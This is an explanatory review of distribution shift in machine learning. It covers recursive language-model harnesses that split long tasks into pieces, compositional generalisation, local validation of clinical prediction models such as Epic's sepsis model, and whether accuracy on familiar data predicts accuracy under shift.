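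The main system, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), keeps a long document outside the prompt, as a variable in a Python session. A root model receives the question and writes code to inspect the document. The code can cut the document into pieces, send each piece to a fresh call of the same model, and combine the replies.

In one training task, the system had to decide whether "location" or "human being" was the more common category among 787 questions. The root model wrote a program that sent the questions out in batches of 20, counted the labels that came back and compared the totals. This took 41 calls. In a test with 6,374 questions, it wrote much the same program and made 321 calls. The task was eight times as long, but each batch still had about 20 questions.

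Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as *locally in-distribution*. They use "in-distribution" loosely, for "prompts that language models can reasonably respond to", whether or not similar prompts occurred in training. This departs from the usual definition and risks circularity, since any call that succeeds could count as in-distribution. They therefore checked the calls separately on the labelling task, where the correct labels were available, and found similarly high accuracy in training and testing.

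For the main experiments they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Training used only short versions of six tasks, and testing used versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the RLM, training adjusted only the root model's behaviour. The comparison systems were

- the same model with the whole text in its prompt;
- Pi, a coding agent that keeps the text in a file and can delegate to sub-agents;
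- a code-only version of the RLM, which cannot make further model calls.

The table gives scores out of 100 on the long versions. Except where marked, the models had trained on the short versions of all six tasks.

| Task | Length increase | Whole text in prompt | Pi | Code only | RLM, untrained | RLM, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find planted passages | 64× | 1 | 33 | 56 | 2 | 88 |
| Follow links in a graph | 2–8× | 8 | 12 | 84 | 30 | 98 |
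| Answer varied questions on documents | 8× | 37 | 20 | 28 | 26 | 40 |
| Label and count questions | 8× | 32 | 20 | 0 | 32 | 60 |
| Label records and list pairs | 4× | 28 | 1 | 34 | 18 | 75 |
| Choose the best answer | 16× | 36 | 10 | 32 | 24 | 46 |

The trained RLM scored highest on every task. Its leads on varied questions (115 examples) and best answers (50 examples) are small for test sets of those sizes, but its other leads are large. Code alone was nearly as good at following links, because a short program for doing so works at any length. It failed at labelling questions, which requires understanding them. The untrained RLM did poorly on most tasks, so the harness alone was not enough.

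The result for the 64-fold increase is less secure than it appears in the table, because the RLM's prompt included detailed advice on planning and delegating. When Zhang and colleagues removed this advice and trained on each task separately, the pattern stayed roughly the same on five tasks, but on the passage-finding task the model learned a method that did not carry over to long texts.

They also tested transfer between subjects. For example, they trained the systems to search Twitter posts for stances and tested them on finding errors in chatbot transcripts. The RLM transferred best in all three of these experiments.

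### When the parts interact

The main objection is that many real tasks do not divide cleanly into parts, and a model must also learn how the parts interact. Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledge that knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help much in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". General patterns can also have exceptions. Kim and Linzen note that English allows "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", although "give" allows both patterns. COGS includes only cases where the general pattern applies, so it cannot detect a model that recombines too freely. In photographs, snow on a camel's back can hide its hump, which nobody could predict from camels and snow separately.

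How much this matters depends on how many parts interact at once. If each of the 20 operations affects only the next one in the chain, there are 400 ordered pairs to learn, a tiny fraction of 3.2 million. If the effects involve three neighbouring operations, there are 8,000 triples to learn. If the result depends on all five in a way that can't be learned from any smaller group, the learner needs all 3.2 million chains, so composition doesn't reduce what it has to learn.

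Zhang and colleagues found that the way a model learns to divide one set of tasks may not suit others. They took the RLM models trained on the six short tasks and tested them on eight harder benchmarks that did not directly share those tasks' structure. The average for a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose only from 46.1 to 48.5. The 30-billion-parameter model improved from 15.3 to 22.3, but it had scored 22.6 without training when given the whole text.

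A more targeted method worked better. Claude Opus 5.5 examined separate examples from each benchmark, proposed a program for dividing the task, and built practice tasks with different content that the same program could solve. Some practice tasks used prepared answers in place of real model calls. Training Qwen3.8-27B mainly on successful examples of the root model's work raised its average by 12.4 points to 58.5, a relative gain of 26.9%. The gains ranged from 30.6 points on a long-document benchmark to 0.1 on a search benchmark. The method also required a capable model to find a suitable way to divide each kind of task in advance.

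Unrelated tasks can interfere with one another when one model handles them in sequence. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks that the newly trained model solved 97.5% of the time, and gave them to it in random groups of four. If success on each task were independent, the model would complete about 0.975⁴, or 90%, of the groups. It completed 55.2%, even with two attempts at each task. Further training taught it to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, which raised the figure to 77.5%. Advising it to do so without further training lowered the figure to 47.2%.

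Before committing to this target, a team can measure accuracy on each part, multiply the results, and compare the product with accuracy on whole chains. If accuracy on the chains is much lower than the product, training on individual parts will not close the gap, and the team needs training data that contains the combinations or a better way to keep the parts separate.

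## The case for validating and adapting at each place of use

Broader data, invariant training and compositional learning are all meant to produce a model that works on cases its makers have not seen. Advocates of a fourth approach consider this unrealistic for many projects. They would have a team pick one specific setting, such as the emergency department of a particular hospital, and test the model there before anyone relies on it. The team would then adapt the model if necessary and keep testing it for as long as it is in use. Another hospital that wanted to use the model would have to run its own tests.

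### Hospital A and hospital B

The best-known statement of this view is *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020). The paper distinguishes models that work only on data like their development data, models that also work at the same hospital in a later period, and models that work at new hospitals as well. Medical journals often ask for evidence from new hospitals, and vendors like to sell one product everywhere. Futoma and colleagues accept that a model may work everywhere for some imaging tasks, such as diagnosing diabetic eye disease, but write that more often "universality is a myth."

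In Futoma and colleagues' main example, hospital A builds a system to predict which patients will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection. A study at hospital A finds that the system helps to prevent outbreaks. Hospital B adopts it and gets poor results, because hospital A has a programme to control antibiotic use and hospital B does not. Futoma and colleagues argue that hospital B's results give hospital A no reason to stop using the system, though hospital A should update it if the antibiotic programme ends. A neighbouring hospital with very similar practices might be able to use the system unchanged.

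The antibiotic programme affects the risk of infection but is not one of the model's inputs. Two patients with identical records can therefore have different risks at the two hospitals. This is a concept shift, and more data from hospital A would not reveal it.

Invariant training tries to avoid such failures by discarding features whose meaning varies between hospitals. Futoma and colleagues object that information about local practice is often highly predictive. For instance, many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts death is largely predicting those decisions. Futoma and colleagues make an exception for research into the biology of a disease, where the results should not depend on which device took the measurements.

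Local accuracy is not enough either. Futoma and colleagues mention data in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because they received more intensive care. A model that rated them low-risk would pass a local test, because the pattern is real at that hospital. It would be dangerous if doctors used it to decide who needs intensive care.

### Testing before use and afterwards

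In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) turn this view into a procedure. They criticise the usual reliance on external validation, which means testing a model on data from outside the place where it was developed. Researchers often choose the external datasets because they are available, and the result holds only for one population, in one facility, during one period. The problem is worst for models with "operational inputs", which describe how a hospital delivers care rather than the patient's biology. Youssef and colleagues would want an explanation if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

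They propose *recurring local validation*. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", recording its predictions without showing them to clinicians, and compares them with patients' outcomes. The hospital can use the same data to fine-tune the model. After putting the model into clinical use, it repeats the test at intervals. Their shorter version of the argument, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), adds that clinicians at different sites may respond differently to the same recommendation, so only a local test can show whether the model is useful as well as accurate.

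Validating at a single hospital also gives a more precise estimate, because variation between hospitals does not add to the error. With 10,000 independent cases from that hospital, the margin of error is about one percentage point, compared with 20 in the earlier tumour example with three hospitals. The smaller margin applies only to the period in which the team collected the cases.

### The Epic sepsis model

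Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can be fatal without early treatment. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes record software for many US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic had reported an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations there and found an AUROC of 0.63. Random guessing would score 0.5.

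Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026) list the study's other results in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its *sensitivity*) and did not flag 83% of patients without sepsis (its *specificity*). Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis (its *positive predictive value*, or PPV).

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap largely to definitions, so the change of hospital does not explain all of it. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one used by US health agencies and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Epic replied, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that the study ignored the fine-tuning a hospital has to do before using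 the model. Epic thereby concedes that the model needs local work.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the effect of place. The study covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and used one definition of sepsis throughout. The original model, whose coefficients are the same everywhere, ran in the background. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the systems.

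By then, clinicians in all four systems were receiving alerts from version 2, which Epic released in 2022. Version 2 lets each site update the model on its own past records, and all four had done so. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon (OHSU) | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
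| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than the original at every site. How much of the improvement came from local tuning is unclear, because Epic had also changed the type of model and none of these four systems tested version 2 without tuning. The thresholds are probably the strongest argument for local validation, because if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer.

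Even after tuning, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not develop sepsis. Over a 12-hour horizon, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, since Epic advises against using the score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

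Some of the variation between sites comes from how hard sepsis is to predict in their patients. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis when they arrived, and worse at specialist hospitals with more complex cases. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports a similar pattern for the original model at nine hospitals. It did worse at those where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses. Local tuning can adapt a model to such patients, but sepsis may still be harder to predict in them than in others.

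When a model is tested after launch, its alerts can influence the labels used to score it. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used depends partly on those orders. Silent mode avoids this problem because doctors don't see the alerts. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the alerts had little effect on the labels here.

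### A drop without any shift

Even for the same model, hospital and patients, the AUROC can also depend on how the predictions are evaluated. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 in silent mode, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted each hospitalisation once, but 0.62 when they evaluated the predictions hour by hour.

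For the first figure, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. This method ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. For the second figure, Tuttle and colleagues went through each hour of the stay, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then averaged the results. The number of false alarms per correct alarm rose from 6 to 24.

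Which number better describes the model's accuracy depends on how the model is used. The hospitalisation figure suits a decision made once per stay, such as whether to put a patient on a watch list, though Tuttle and colleagues consider it biased upwards. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences. A hospital that compared a vendor's result per hospitalisation with its own result per prediction could easily mistake the difference for a distribution shift.

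Muting repeated alerts can also affect measured performance. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. A local test should therefore include the alert settings that the hospital will use.

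The definition of the outcome also affects measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one locally trained version of the model at Mass General Brigham against three standard definitions of sepsis. Its AUROC per encounter was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

### When only the prevalence changes

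Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of patients at the first hospital have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, the model flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are not. Its PPV is 80/170, or 47%.

At a second hospital, only 2% of patients have the disease, but the features of ill patients and of healthy patients are distributed as they were at the first. This is a pure label shift, so sensitivity and specificity do not change. Among 1,000 patients, the model flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy, so its PPV is 16/114, or 14%. The same model's alerts were nearly as likely to be right as wrong at the first hospital, but about six in seven are false at the second.

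The hospital can correct the predicted risks without retraining:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Here the factor is (2/98) / (10/90), or about 0.18. A patient whose predicted risk was 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, now has odds of 0.18 to 1, which is a risk of 16%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of patients, so it cannot improve the AUC, but it does show where to put the threshold. To get an alert whenever the risk exceeds 20%, the hospital needs to set the threshold at 58% on the old scale. It will get fewer false alarms but miss more cases.

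In Wong and colleagues' results, MetroHealth had false alarms for only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% at OHSU, yet its PPV was lower because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as at OHSU, and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. But hospitals seldom differ only in prevalence. Where sepsis is common, the patients without it are often sicker too, and harder to tell apart from those who have it.

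Each kind of shift calls for a different remedy.

| Shift | Example | What the site needs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | the disease is rarer but looks the same | its local frequency | recalibrate and choose a new threshold |
| Covariate shift | patients are older, but the risk for a given record is the same | local records, without outcomes | reweight the old cases to match |
| Concept shift | the same record means a different risk | local records with outcomes | collect new labels and retrain |

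Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can do harm. Under pure covariate shift, a patient with a correctly predicted risk of 50% still has a risk of 50%, even if the disease has become rarer overall, but the correction for label shift would lower the prediction to 16%. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers statistical tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X), all on comparable scales, to help teams identify the kind of shift. A hospital with some labelled local cases can also run a simpler check. It can test whether sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold are unchanged, as expected under label shift, or whether previously correct risk estimates still hold, as expected under covariate shift.

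### Concept shift in tabular data

Retraining takes the most resources of the three remedies, so it matters how often a site will need it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 model configurations. Changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift, and they were the main cause in about 80% of the 169 source-target pairs where performance fell significantly. That percentage covers only the shifts that harmed performance.

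*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the pattern to missing variables and hidden confounders. For instance, two people with the same education and working hours may earn different amounts because they live in US states with different local wages, which the table doesn't record. Photographs are different because people tend to label the same picture the same way everywhere. Hospital records are usually more like the income table, and the column they lack is the antibiotic programme.

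These findings support local validation for tabular data, because source data may reveal little about how the relation between inputs and outcome changes at the target. The case is weaker for tasks where the input contains nearly everything that determines the answer.

### Estimating accuracy without local labels

Labels can be slow and expensive to collect, so a hospital may want to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled records, for example by importance weighting. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older ones. At the first hospital, 30% of patients are older, so overall accuracy is 90.5%. At a new hospital, 60% are older, and reweighting gives an estimate of 86%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that P(Y|X), the probability of each label given a patient's record, is unchanged. If it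 differs at the new hospital, the model's true accuracy may not be 86%, but the estimate will stay the same.

Even the labelled data may be unrepresentative. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) considers hospitals that know the outcome only for patients selected by an earlier decision, such as a doctor's decision to test them. Matching the two populations by age would not correct for that selection.

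Other methods estimate accuracy at a new site from the model's confidence. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) first measures the model's accuracy on labelled source data. If that accuracy is 90%, ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of the source cases exceed. If 80% of cases at the new site exceed that level, ATC estimates 80% accuracy there.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets in *ODP-Bench*. For each dataset, they compared each method's estimated ranking of the models with the true ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives results for ATC and two other methods that did relatively well overall. "Agreement" uses how often different models give the same answer, and COTT compares predicted labels at the target with true labels at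 the source.

| Dataset and shift | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial image corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

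On the last three datasets, a spurious correlation that is strong in the training data does not hold in the test group. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training photographs are women, but the test group consists of blond men. Yu and colleagues suggest that models tend to classify these men as not blond with high confidence. A method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy will then take these wrong predictions as likely to be correct.

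To check this explanation, they tested five methods on single categories of another dataset, PACS. These categories also form subgroups but have no strong spurious correlation. The methods worked reasonably well, with average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because PACS differs from the other datasets in more than one way.

Rank correlations also give little indication of whether an estimate of 80% is close to the truth, which a hospital with a single model needs to know. Estimates made without labels seem useful as an early warning or for deciding where to collect labels first. They are a poor substitute for labels when the team suspects a shortcut, because the failure is then most likely to go unnoticed.

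### Hospitals with few patients and few staff

An obvious objection is that many sites cannot do all this. A small rural hospital may have few cases of sepsis and no data scientists. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, point out that most clinical prediction tools also bring continuing obligations, including monitoring, cybersecurity and control of software changes. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that leaving data-poor regions out of datasets may perpetuate global health inequity. Local validation could also worsen this inequity if only well-staffed hospitals can do it.

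The objection is more serious for training a model locally than for validating it or correcting for label shift. Dutta and colleagues' study included two small rural hospitals, which together had 102 sepsis cases among 11,215 encounters in about five and a half months. That is enough to estimate the frequency of sepsis as 0.9%, give or take 0.2 percentage points, and so to correct for label shift. If the model caught 60% of the cases, the margin of error on its sensitivity would be about 10 percentage points, which is rough but precise enough to reveal a serious failure. However, the local version of the model was trained on about 250,000 encounters from across the whole network, and these two hospitals would need about ten years to collect that many.

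They did not need to, because they could share a model with their larger neighbours. Its AUROC at the two hospitals was 0.89, the same as for the whole network. Youssef and colleagues add that even small amounts of local data can help fine-tune an existing model, and that a hospital without past records can start in silent mode. They reject skipping the pilot when another hospital's patients seem similar, because no validated measure of similarity exists and two hospitals with similar patients may still work very differently.

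A small site could also train a simpler model. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of predictions for intensive-care patients, reports that simple models trained only on local data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah of Stanford, one of Youssef's co-authors, proposes that hospitals share recipes for building useful local models rather than one general model.

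These replies address the shortage of data better than the shortage of staff. Someone still has to define the outcome, extract the records and decide what to do about a bad result. According to Wong and colleagues, health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original Epic model. If a site will not do this work, a vendor's promise of local validation offers little protection, and how well the model performs on arrival matters a great deal.

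## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy under shift?

A hospital that cannot test a model itself has to rely on results from elsewhere, and the easiest result for a vendor to supply is accuracy on data like the training data (ID accuracy). If models with higher ID accuracy also do better at new hospitals, the vendor can aim for the highest ID accuracy on the broadest data available, and methods that search for invariant features add little. If the relation sometimes reverses, choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy will sometimes mean choosing the worst one for the new hospital.

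### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy comes from image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on data from the training distribution. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line.

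The line is clearest on a transformed scale. The *probit* transform replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose the line for some shift is

probit(OOD accuracy) = probit(ID accuracy) − 0.5

A model with 84.1% ID accuracy then has a transformed OOD accuracy of 0.5, which corresponds to 69.1%. A model with 97.7% ID accuracy has a transformed OOD accuracy of 1.5, or 93.3%. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy falls from 15 points to about 4, although both models are on the same line.

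The table gives some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | new images, similar recipe (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | new images, same recipe (ImageNetV2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | same classes, another source (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
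| Satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

In follow-up tests on several of these shifts, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same distribution changed its accuracy on familiar and shifted data together, following the same linear relationship.

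A team still needs labelled OOD data to find its own line relating ID accuracy to OOD accuracy. Without that data, it can use ID accuracy to rank its models but can't predict their OOD accuracy. Even the ranking is less certain than an R² of 0.99 suggests, because that figure comes from models that ranged from poor to excellent. ID accuracy may be enough to rank a modern network against a nearest-neighbour classifier, but not to rank two good networks.

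Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. One was Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from five hospitals, where models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Another was CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the images. They concluded that better ID performance reliably improved OOD performance on the shifts with a clear linear trend, but they left open whether improving ID performance was the best way to improve OOD performance.

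### DomainBed

If accuracy under shift depends mainly on ID accuracy, a well-tuned ordinary model should be hard to beat on new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested this with DomainBed, software for comparing methods under equal conditions. They took seven image datasets, hid one domain at a time and trained on the others. For each hidden domain, they tried 20 random choices of settings for each of nine methods, including ordinary training. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

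Carefully tuned plain training beat the best published average on all four datasets compared. On PACS, which shows seven kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, against the previous best of 84.5%. It led by 0.8 to 2 points on the other three datasets. Part of the improvement probably came from using a larger network, since most earlier work on PACS had used a smaller one. Some earlier papers also did not explain how they chose their settings, so tuning on the test domain may have inflated their results.

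Comparisons within DomainBed avoid both problems. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints PACS scores for eleven methods. Plain training scored 85.5%, IRM 83.5%, group DRO 84.4% and CORAL (a feature-matching method) 86.2%. The best of the eleven, SagNet, scored 86.3%, 0.8 points above plain training.

These results make it hard to defend specialised methods as a general default, but they are a weaker test of invariance than they appear. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label is right. For example, a sketch of a horse is still labelled as a horse. IRM is meant for features whose relation to the label changes, and six of the seven datasets may contain few harmful changes of that kind.

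*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) also objects that the networks in such comparisons usually start from pretraining on labelled images, which may already have taught them something about the "unseen" domain. The paper recommends pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and testing on several domains instead of one.

### Causal features in sixteen tables

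Tables allow a more direct test, because a researcher can use the meanings of the columns to judge which ones are causes. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained separate models on all the columns, on only those that almost certainly influence the outcome, and on a wider set of "arguably causal" columns.

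One task is to predict whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis, with racial groups as the domains. The strict causal set has four columns: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The wider set has 17, including obesity and diet. The full table has 25, including hypertension and heart disease, which diabetes makes more likely.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new one. Their accuracy also fell no further in the new domain than that of models restricted to causal columns. Adding columns that the outcome influences, such as hypertension in the diabetes task, improved accuracy in the new domain. Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM and similar methods, which typically did about as well as standard models restricted to causal columns.

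Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising because the strict selection discards so many columns, keeping only 5 of 7,491 for two of the hospital tasks. More importantly, discarding them did not make the drop under shift any smaller. In theory, causes are the safest predictors when the inputs can change by any amount, but only if the table contains all the direct causes and the process that produces the outcome stays the same. The income table, for example, fails the first condition because it omits local wages.

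A feature can also have a stable relation to the outcome without causing it. Diabetes presumably raises the risk of hypertension in every racial group, so hypertension can help predict diabetes in all of them. The study is therefore strong evidence against selecting features because they are causes, but weaker evidence against selecting them because they are stable.

In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features did best only after a strong shift. This matches the river example, where the gauge is the better predictor until it breaks. They argue that it is now up to advocates of causal methods to produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. That seems fair, since none of the 16 tasks provided one.

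### Datasets where the relation reverses

In Coloured MNIST, classifying by colour is more accurate than classifying by shape in training but much less accurate at test. This shows that such a reversal is possible, although the dataset was designed to produce it.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for reversals in data not designed to produce them. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random starting points and stopping after one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within nearly all of the ten networks, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on data from the new hospital.

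These versions differed little in ID accuracy. To widen the range, Teney and colleagues trained additional last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of each group to rely on different features. OOD accuracy now rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then clearly fell.

They also showed how earlier studies could have missed the pattern. When they kept only the models retrained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph, the downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. They describe five possible relations between ID and OOD accuracy, four of them from earlier work.

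| Pattern across models | Explanation |
|---|---|
| OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy | the shift is mild |
| similar ID accuracy, widely varying OOD accuracy | several sets of features fit the training data, and only some still work after the shift |
| no clear trend | the same, but the task is hard enough that ID accuracy varies too |
| low OOD accuracy for every model | the shift is too severe for anything to transfer |
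| OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises | features that help on familiar data mislead after the shift |

Some of the models trained with the penalty are too poor for anyone to deploy, so the results without it matter more in practice. Teney and colleagues trained standard networks with well-known methods on five other datasets and found inverse relations between ID and OOD accuracy, to differing extents, in four. On Waterbirds and a collection of research papers split by time, two of the clearest cases, ID and OOD accuracy often peaked at different stages of training. A team that used ID data to decide when to stop would then have missed the model with the best OOD accuracy.

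*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant "nuisance" features, can be enough to make the relation between ID and OOD accuracy negative.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Plain training does so well on the standard tests that it is hard to see how reversals could occur in real data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, also presented at ICLR 2026, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests are the reason, because most popular OOD datasets do not include the harmful changes in spurious correlation that researchers use them to study.

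Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. If a second hospital also took most of its X-rays after treatment, the tube would still predict the diagnosis there, so a test at that hospital would not expose the shortcut, however different its scanners were.

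The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. In a workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo describe one such condition in words. The spurious correlation has to reverse outside the training distribution, or its signal has to become weak enough relative to the noise.

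The word "sufficiently" matters, as Coloured MNIST can show. In training, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%.

| How often colour is right at test | Colour rule at test | Shape rule at test | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% | positive |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | negative |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | strongly negative |

In the first row the spurious correlation has weakened, but the model that relies on it is still more accurate. The model that relies on shape is more accurate only when colour predicts the correct label less than 75% of the time.

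Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, but they found that most of the leading OOD datasets still had it. They recommend that researchers prefer datasets without it and avoid averaging results across datasets, because the average can hide the results of the few tests that matter.

The argument explains why a near-tie on PACS is weak evidence about the chest-tube problem. A dataset without a linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy doesn't necessarily contain a harmful spurious correlation, since a very severe shift can also remove the trend. Datasets chosen because they lack the trend also can't be used to estimate how often it fails in practice. If the shifts a company faces all resemble those in the "misspecified" benchmarks, ID accuracy will be a good guide to accuracy under shift.

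### An average that rises while a subset falls

A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain cases on which models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate. Suppose a vendor has three models, and a new hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a condition that makes a shortcut misleading.

| Model | ID accuracy | Other 800 patients | 200 patients with the condition | All 1,000 |
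|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 600 right (75%) | 140 right (70%) | 74% |
| B | 85% | 680 right (85%) | 120 right (60%) | 80% |
| C | 90% | 744 right (93%) | 96 right (48%) | 84% |

Average accuracy at the new hospital rises with each improvement in ID accuracy, but accuracy for patients with the condition falls each time. Model C does slightly worse than a coin toss on these patients.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method for finding such subsets when nobody knows the condition. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. For each dataset, the table gives the largest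 subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
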